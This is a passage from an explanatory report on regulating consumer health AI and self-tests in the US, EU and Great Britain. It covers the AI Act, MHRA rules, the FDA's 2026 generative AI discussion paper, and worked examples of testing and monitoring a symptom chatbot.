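| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Laboratories certified under CLIA, including commercial ones | Health institutions, whose main purpose is caring for patients or promoting public health |
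| Scale | Companies can test samples from the whole country | No manufacture on an industrial scale |
| Safety and performance | No requirements under device law | The general requirements still apply |
| Commercial alternatives | Make no difference | The institution must explain why an equivalent test on the market won't do (from the end of 2030) |
| Public information | No general register | The institution must publish a declaration about the test |

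A hospital laboratory can still adapt a test for its own patients, which was the laboratories' strongest case for an exemption in the American dispute. A company that sells wellness tests by post would struggle to qualify. Under the regulation's preamble, gyms, spas and wellness centres are not health institutions, and the ban on industrial manufacture rules out the way a large testing company operates.

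Selling from abroad doesn't avoid the rules either. Article 6 requires a test to comply if a company uses it to provide a diagnostic service online to someone in the EU, even if the test never leaves the company's laboratory. The American court's distinction between a device and a service would therefore not help a laboratory in Texas that sells results to a customer in France. The rule is harder to enforce against that laboratory, however, because European authorities cannot inspect it as easily as one in Lyon.

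The Commission wants to relax this exemption as well. It would drop the condition about equivalent tests before that condition starts to apply, and let institutions transfer in-house tests to one another when patient safety or public health requires it. It would also exempt central laboratories that make tests only for clinical trials. Trevino complained in September 2026, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, that the debate had almost ignored the changes to the rules on diagnostic tests. These changes would mainly help hospitals and researchers, and would not obviously open the exemption to companies that sell to consumers.

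### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI. As passed in 2024, the Act included in this category any AI medical device that must be assessed by a notified body. The maker must train and test the software on data that represent the people it is for, keep records of how it operates, allow for human oversight, and achieve a suitable level of accuracy. The requirement for representative data matters most for consumer products, because device studies have often enrolled patients who differ from the eventual buyers. The Act doesn't require proof that users benefit.

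These duties have not started. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to a list of sensitive uses that includes triage of emergency patients, and the second to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, describes ending double regulation as another aim of the agreement behind the amendment.

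Medical devices may never face the AI Act's high-risk requirements in full. As part of its device reform, the Commission proposed moving the two device regulations to a different part of the Act's annex, where those requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could later write similar requirements into device law. Companies would then follow one set of rules instead of two, but whether patients lost any protection would depend on what the Commission wrote and when.

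The Act does little about health advice from a general chatbot. The chatbot's provider must make clear that users are talking to a machine, and developers of the largest models must assess certain serious risks, but neither has to show that the chatbot gives correct answers about chest pain.

### Great Britain's older rules

Great Britain kept the rules it had before the EU's regulation took effect, so it has no Rule 11. Under *Appendix 1* to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) guidance on stand-alone software, a symptom checker that is a device belongs in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". Otherwise it belongs in class I, which requires no outside review. The MHRA adds that for lay users even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis, so a strict reading could put many symptom checkers in class IIa.

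Other software is unlikely to be a device at all. This includes programs that list every condition matching the symptoms in an order unrelated to likelihood, such as alphabetically, and programs that only tell the user where to go, such as a GP or an accident and emergency department. The first exclusion is reasonable, because the program makes no judgement about the user. The second covers the advice that caused most concern in the tests of chatbots. An app that tells someone with diabetic ketoacidosis to book a GP appointment could avoid review, even though one that names the condition and sends them to hospital could need it.

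The MHRA has planned stricter rules for software since 2022. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to do more to monitor their products and report incidents. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to recommend how to regulate AI in healthcare. Great Britain accepts devices with a European CE mark, so the EU's requirements, and any loosening of them, affect what British consumers can buy.

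Rules don't guarantee usable evidence, as self-tests show. In 2023, University of Birmingham researchers bought 30 self-tests from local shops, for conditions including vitamin deficiency, high cholesterol and bowel cancer. In two studies published in the *BMJ* in 2025, they found problems with the equipment, instructions or advice for many of the tests, and often could not find public evidence for the accuracy claims on the packets. Most of these tests did not involve AI, but a shopper faces the same difficulty finding evidence for an app's claims.

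### ChatGPT Health as a test case

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it excluded users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. It gave no reason in the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) explained that regulations there require extra compliance measures, but the passage was about privacy, not medical devices. European privacy law gives health data special protection, which could explain the exclusion even if Rule 11 played no part.

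The comparison became less useful in July, when OpenAI relaunched the feature for American users only. In early December it was still limited to the United States, so people in Canada and Japan, like those in France, could not use it. OpenAI has not explained this restriction either. One practical reason may be that the feature connects to American hospitals' record systems.

Its absence from Europe is therefore weak evidence that European rules keep unproven products away from consumers. People in Paris and London can still type their blood results into ordinary ChatGPT and ask what they mean.

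## What evidence could be required before AI advice reaches users?

Regulators could require a company to show, before launch, that its finished product recognises emergencies and that ordinary people make better decisions with it. Both tests would probably take months. Proving that users end up healthier takes much longer, and some failures appear only in real use, so part of the evidence has to come after launch. The FDA described a similar scheme in August 2026 but has not adopted it, and it would not apply to a chatbot that isn't legally a medical device.

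### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on devices that use AI to write text or create images. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the paper's ideas.

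The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The agency does not explain which functions count as devices, a gap that Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls critically important for many developers. For example, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personalised wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission. If Dexcom is right, none of the tests in the FDA's discussion paper would apply to the feature.

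Formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and Covington notes that the main guidance documents followed years later.

Reviewers usually check software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks a generative device, such as a chatbot, may have too many of both for this to be practical. Medical schools have the same problem, since no exam can include every patient a doctor will meet. The FDA therefore suggests examining a device's main skills and then confirming them in more realistic settings.

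### Scoring the risk

How much evidence a company needs would depend on two things: how far the software directs or takes action, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA describes four levels of activity. Software can give information without directing anyone, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely on its own. The FDA's own examples, as Innolitics describes them, show how the two scales combine:

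| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs an emergency visit |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the score. The agency may rate advice to patients as more serious because patients can't check it. Reviewers would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily would also count as a harm. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary care, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust among the effects the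 FDA is considering.

These principles would put most symptom chatbots towards the risky end. But the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its three existing device classes.

### Ten things to test

The FDA calls its first stage benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without involving patients. A company would choose from ten elements according to the product's use and risk. The examples here apply them to a symptom chatbot:

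| Element | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | The user mentions a stiff neck only in the fifth message |
| Staying within its role | The user pleads for a dose of a prescription drug |
| Expressing uncertainty | The symptoms fit both a harmless and a dangerous cause |
| Clinical knowledge | The user is pregnant and asks about a common painkiller |
| Gathering information | The user reports only a headache, and the chatbot must ask how it began |
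| Handling numbers | The user types an impossible temperature |
| Communication | A person who reads poorly has to understand what to do next |
| Consistency | Several users describe the same symptoms in different words |
| Performance across groups | Users write in different dialects |
| Taking actions | The chatbot tries to book an appointment and the booking fails |

The company would have to test "the final user-facing device", not just the underlying model, so the test could catch faults like ChatGPT Health's inconsistent crisis banner. A chatbot would also fail if it refused too many reasonable questions, so a company could not pass by making its product too restrictive to be useful.

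The FDA wants graders, including AI graders, to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Independence alone would not have prevented the two AI graders in the triage replication from disagreeing. Graders also need rules, set in advance, for scoring advice such as "get seen today".

According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering shared benchmarks. These would let reviewers compare products directly, but developers could train their models on the questions, deliberately or not. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly would reduce this problem.

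### Five ways to confirm the results

Good benchmark scores might not carry over to real use, so the FDA lists five kinds of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour:

1. The company runs the device on messages or records from past patients.
2. The device runs alongside real care, but nobody sees its output (shadow deployment).
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
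5. Researchers follow new users in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case, which is sensible for software that drafts a report for a radiologist to check. But for a chatbot that people use on their own, only the fifth option can show what users do with the advice. In the Oxford experiment, people using chatbots did far worse than the models did alone, and the first four methods could easily miss a gap like that.

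Shadow deployment is also harder for a consumer product, because people at home have no other care for it to run alongside. A nurse telephone line would be a reasonable substitute. The chatbot could read each caller's description and record its advice, and researchers could compare this with what the nurse said and what happened to the caller. But the nurse would have asked many of the questions, so the test would be a poor measure of how well the chatbot questions people.

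The standard that AI advice should meet is also unsettled. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two possible standards: a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". Both compare the chatbot with a doctor, but many users would otherwise use a search engine or do nothing, so a product could fall short of the median doctor and still help them. A company that makes this argument should have to prove that its product helps users more than those alternatives do.

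### What the comments asked for

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments after setting a deadline of 19 October. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want developers to be responsible for how their devices perform, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is even stronger for products sold directly to consumers, because no hospital has vetted the software.

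Business groups worry more about unclear rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part risk score but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that if a small change in description can greatly increase the regulatory burden, companies will design around the category boundaries instead of the risks. The two imaginary blood pressure bands described earlier, which have the same sensor but different claims, show that this is already possible.

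The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier just because its user is a patient. It would judge risk by what stands between the output and the medical decision, including any review by a qualified person. The principle is fair, but it doesn't help most direct-to-consumer products, because nobody reviews their advice before the user acts on it.

Others think the FDA's scope is too narrow. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. This would cover the products most people use, but the FDA probably could not do it under the current device definition, which depends on the maker's intended purpose.

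After an FDA meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### Licensing software like a doctor

The FDA's approach draws partly on proposals for licensing medical AI, including one that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026. Eglovitch quotes the agency's summary of two recent proposals of this kind. The proposals describe generative AI as too broad, changeable and opaque for ordinary device review, and recommend licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

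Licensing would suit general chatbots better than device law does in one respect. Doctors need a licence because of what they do, whatever they call it, so a law that required a licence for giving individual medical advice could cover a chatbot even if its maker disclaims any medical purpose. A regulator could also suspend the licence, much as CMS can act against a laboratory's certificate.

The main weakness is that passing an exam is less informative about software than about a person. Examiners can test a doctor on a few hundred questions because people who answer them correctly usually have related abilities too. A chatbot's abilities can be much less even. In January, ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke in its test but usually gave advice that was not urgent enough for a severe asthma attack. The Oxford study also found that exam scores poorly predicted how well a model's users did.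 Supervised practice with real people would therefore have to count for much more than the exam.

A chatbot's errors can also harm more people than a doctor's, because it can give the same bad advice to everyone who describes the same symptoms, while a doctor with a dangerous habit harms only her own patients. A company can also replace the model overnight, and a doctor's knowledge rarely changes that fast.

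States, not the FDA, license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Fifty state licences for one chatbot would be hard to manage, but a national licence would probably need an act of Congress.

### Vetting companies instead of products

The FDA has already tried to judge companies instead of individual products. In 2017, it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily, for a pilot called Pre-Cert. The FDA planned to assess how well a company develops and tests software, then give its products a lighter review or none, and use data from real users to catch problems. This approach was attractive because a trusted company could update an app quickly, without waiting for the FDA each time.

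The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. In its final report, the FDA concluded that a new approach of this kind would require a change in the law.

The pilot had other problems besides the legal obstacle. Good working methods make errors less likely but don't show that a particular product works. OpenAI presumably followed the same procedures for all of ChatGPT Health's advice, yet the quality of that advice varied from one emergency to another. A company can also lose the ability to monitor a product while its reputation is still good. Pear Therapeutics, another company in the pilot, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023.

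Vetting companies would still be useful alongside product tests. A regulator that relies on a company to report its own failures needs to know whether the company keeps proper records, investigates complaints and can withdraw a bad update quickly.

### Labels, disclosure and restraint

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in *JAMA* that full device review of wellness products could stifle innovation (summarised in Craven, 2026, *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*). He would leave alone products that mainly encourage healthy habits. Those that interpret an individual's body or influence decisions about seeking care would face "graduated evidentiary standards", with independent validation, clearer labels, standardised disclosure of the evidence, and monitoring of popular products.

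In a companion article, Gregory Curfman, executive editor of *JAMA*, argues that regulators should save strict rules for cases where the public clearly needs protection. He points out that low-risk wellness software is not a medical device under current law. Whyte accepts that the FDA may need greater powers.

Curfman's argument is convincing for a step counter but weaker when nobody has measured the risk, because regulators can't see that protection is necessary until someone collects the evidence. A user who gets a falsely normal blood pressure reading, for instance, has no reason to complain at the time. Curfman expects future regulation to focus on the boundary between wellness and diagnosis as it blurs.

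One problem with labels is that a grade applies to a single claim, not a whole product. A watch could deserve a high grade for measuring pulse and a low one for detecting hypertension. A chatbot might need hundreds of grades, and most users would probably remember only the best one. Whyte's system would also require the FDA to change its wellness policy, which bars claims of clinical accuracy.

Public disclosure would be the cheapest of these reforms. A company could publish which version it tested, on how many cases, who graded the answers and how many emergencies the product missed. 23andMe already has to publish performance data for its authorised reports. One objection is that few customers will read this information. HeHealth disclosed the weaknesses in the evidence for Calmara in its own paper but left them out of its advertising.

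Researchers could also try to repeat a published test, and the FTC could compare its results with the advertising. The FDA's paper includes a confidential form of disclosure, in which the developer of an underlying model could voluntarily give the agency information about the model's training data and known failures. This would help the agency's reviewers, but the public would not see it.

### A symptom chatbot, step by step

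For example, a company might want to sell a chatbot that tells adults with new symptoms whether to go to an emergency department, see a doctor or stay at home.

The company could be required to define its claim, for example that the chatbot sends at least 99% of people with an emergency to the emergency department, and no more than 5% of everyone else. The claim needs both numbers because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. At exactly those rates, if one conversation in 100 is an emergency, 10,000 conversations would produce 99 correct warnings and 495 false ones.

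The company has to record the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters and any websites it searches, and keep them all unchanged during the test. If it rents the model from another developer, it needs a contract that guarantees access to one version and advance notice of changes.

A company can also limit how much the language model decides. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as having "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". A symptom chatbot could similarly use a model to talk to the user and fixed rules to choose the level of care. The rules would be much easier to test, although the model could still misunderstand what the user said. The government doesn't seem to count UpDoc's product as generative AI, since a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative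 AI device.

**Test the deployed product.** Independent clinicians agree on a set of emergencies in advance, and testers describe them to the chatbot as a user would and answer its follow-up questions. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of 59 emergencies in a row without a miss would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 59 emergencies therefore puts the miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Putting it below 1% takes 299. The numbers rise if the chatbot makes any mistakes:

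| Emergencies missed in the test | Emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company should choose the size of the test and the number of misses it will allow before testing starts. Otherwise it could keep adding cases until the result looked good. A test that allows no misses can also fail a good product. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 299 emergencies in a test only about 22% of the time, so its maker might prefer a larger test that allows a few misses.

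The emergencies must be independent, so 16 versions of one asthma attack don't count as 16 cases. They should also resemble the emergencies that users are likely to have. If only ten of the 299 cases were meningitis, a chatbot with a perfect score could still miss about a quarter of meningitis cases. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of ten conditions, the company would need 2,990 emergencies.

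**The company then tests the chatbot with users.** It randomly assigns people to use either the chatbot or their usual source, and compares their decisions. In the Oxford study, about 43% of participants chose the right level of care. A trial would need roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 50%. The FDA's comprehension tests for 23andMe are a useful model for recruiting varied participants, but this trial should measure users' decisions as well as their understanding.

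**Monitoring after launch** would require the company to find its 299 emergencies among ordinary questions about coughs and rashes, whereas before launch it can write them or take them from medical records. If one conversation in 100 is an emergency, the company would have to review about 29,900 conversations to find 299. A clinician who spent three minutes on each would need almost 1,500 hours.

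Clinicians would also need to read conversations in which the chatbot did not advise emergency care, because those would contain any emergencies it missed. This would take longer, but another AI could pick out suspicious conversations, as long as clinicians also checked a random sample of the rest. Transcripts would still leave out anything the user didn't type. Someone who never mentioned his chest pain would appear to have indigestion, so the company would also have to contact a sample of users later and ask what happened to them.

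### How much uncertainty to accept before sale

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold if the company monitors it more afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three monitoring options: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance.

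Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, strongly supports requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a product and one group of people, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics's clients would benefit from lighter review, but its point about changing software is correct.

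The argument against the trade is that the company finds errors by exposing users to them. The best chatbot in the July 2026 test gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of emergencies. At that rate, a company would give about 24 people unsafe advice while collecting its 299 emergencies. Tests with written cases could reveal a miss rate that high without endangering anyone, so it makes little sense to leave them until after launch.

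The number of users also matters. A small app with 1,000 conversations a week would take about 30 weeks to collect 299 emergencies. If the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week had one conversation each, ChatGPT would collect that many in about a minute. It would also see three million emergencies a week, so even a 1% miss rate would mean 30,000 misses a week. A company of that size should release a new health product to a small group first, because it would learn almost as quickly and put far fewer people at risk.

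Allowing a product to be sold with less evidence in exchange for data later also requires a way to enforce the later commitment. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Germany's provisional listing for health apps sets a deadline for results and removes apps if the results are poor, a safeguard the FDA's paper leaves undecided.

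The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first getting premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Limbic published a randomised, double-blind evaluation of its therapy software in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, but Innolitics points out that the public record does not show exactly what evidence the FDA reviewed. Publishing that evidence would help other companies and outside researchers see how much uncertainty the agency accepted.

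### When an update should trigger retesting

The FDA suggests testing a modified device again on the same skills. A company could also get approval in advance for a plan that specifies which changes it may make and what tests each must pass, as 23andMe did for its BRCA report. A chatbot needs a broader retest than a genetic chip, since one change can affect all its advice. A reasonable plan for the symptom chatbot might look like this:

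| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New colours or layout, with the same questions and advice | A quick check that the product still works |
| New hidden instructions, safety filter or search source | The full set of emergencies and ordinary cases |
| New or retrained model | The full set, plus a user trial if the chatbot asks or explains things differently |
| New claim or new type of user, such as children | New cases and a new user trial |
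| No known change | The full set on a regular schedule, in case a supplier has changed the model |

Retesting will not catch every bad update. If an update raised the miss rate from 1% to 3%, a test of 299 emergencies would produce about nine misses on average instead of three. A company that withdrew any update with seven or more misses would catch this one about 80% of the time, and would wrongly withdraw an update that left the miss rate at 1% about 3% of the time. The company could do better by comparing the old and new versions case by case and having clinicians examine every emergency where the advice became less urgent.

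Retesting should not delay an urgent repair. If a company discovers that its chatbot is telling people with meningitis to rest at home, it should fix or switch off that advice immediately and run the full tests afterwards.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring evidence before sale can hurt people who have no good alternative. Cost and the lack of a regular provider are major reasons some Americans ask AI about their health, and a six-month delay in releasing a useful chatbot hurts them more than it hurts a wealthy person with a doctor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework could delay access to beneficial tools, and mentions underserved communities among those who could gain from them.

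People with poor access to care are also the most exposed to bad advice, because a doctor is less likely to correct it. Suppose 1,000 people with an emergency would use a new chatbot each month, and 30% of them would wait too long to get help without it. Delaying its release by six months would leave 600 more people waiting too long if the chatbot cut that share to 20%, but would spare 600 people if it raised the share to 40%. Nobody can know which is true before testing the product with users.

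The existing evidence is mixed. Participants in the Oxford study chose care no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources, while a good symptom checker improved decisions in another trial. Unnecessarily delaying products that improve decisions would do real harm.

When a company must do each test should therefore depend partly on how long the test takes. Researchers began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch, so running a prepared set of emergencies need not delay a product for long. The Oxford team collected data from 1,298 people in about three months. A trial that measures deaths or serious illness can take many years, and few chatbots would still be using the same model at the end. For advice about emergencies, it is reasonable to require the first two tests before launch and gather evidence on health outcomes afterwards.

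A delay would also affect fewer people than it seems, because someone who can't get a new health chatbot can still ask a general one. But for the same reason, strict rules for dedicated health products could push people towards assistants that no regulator has reviewed.
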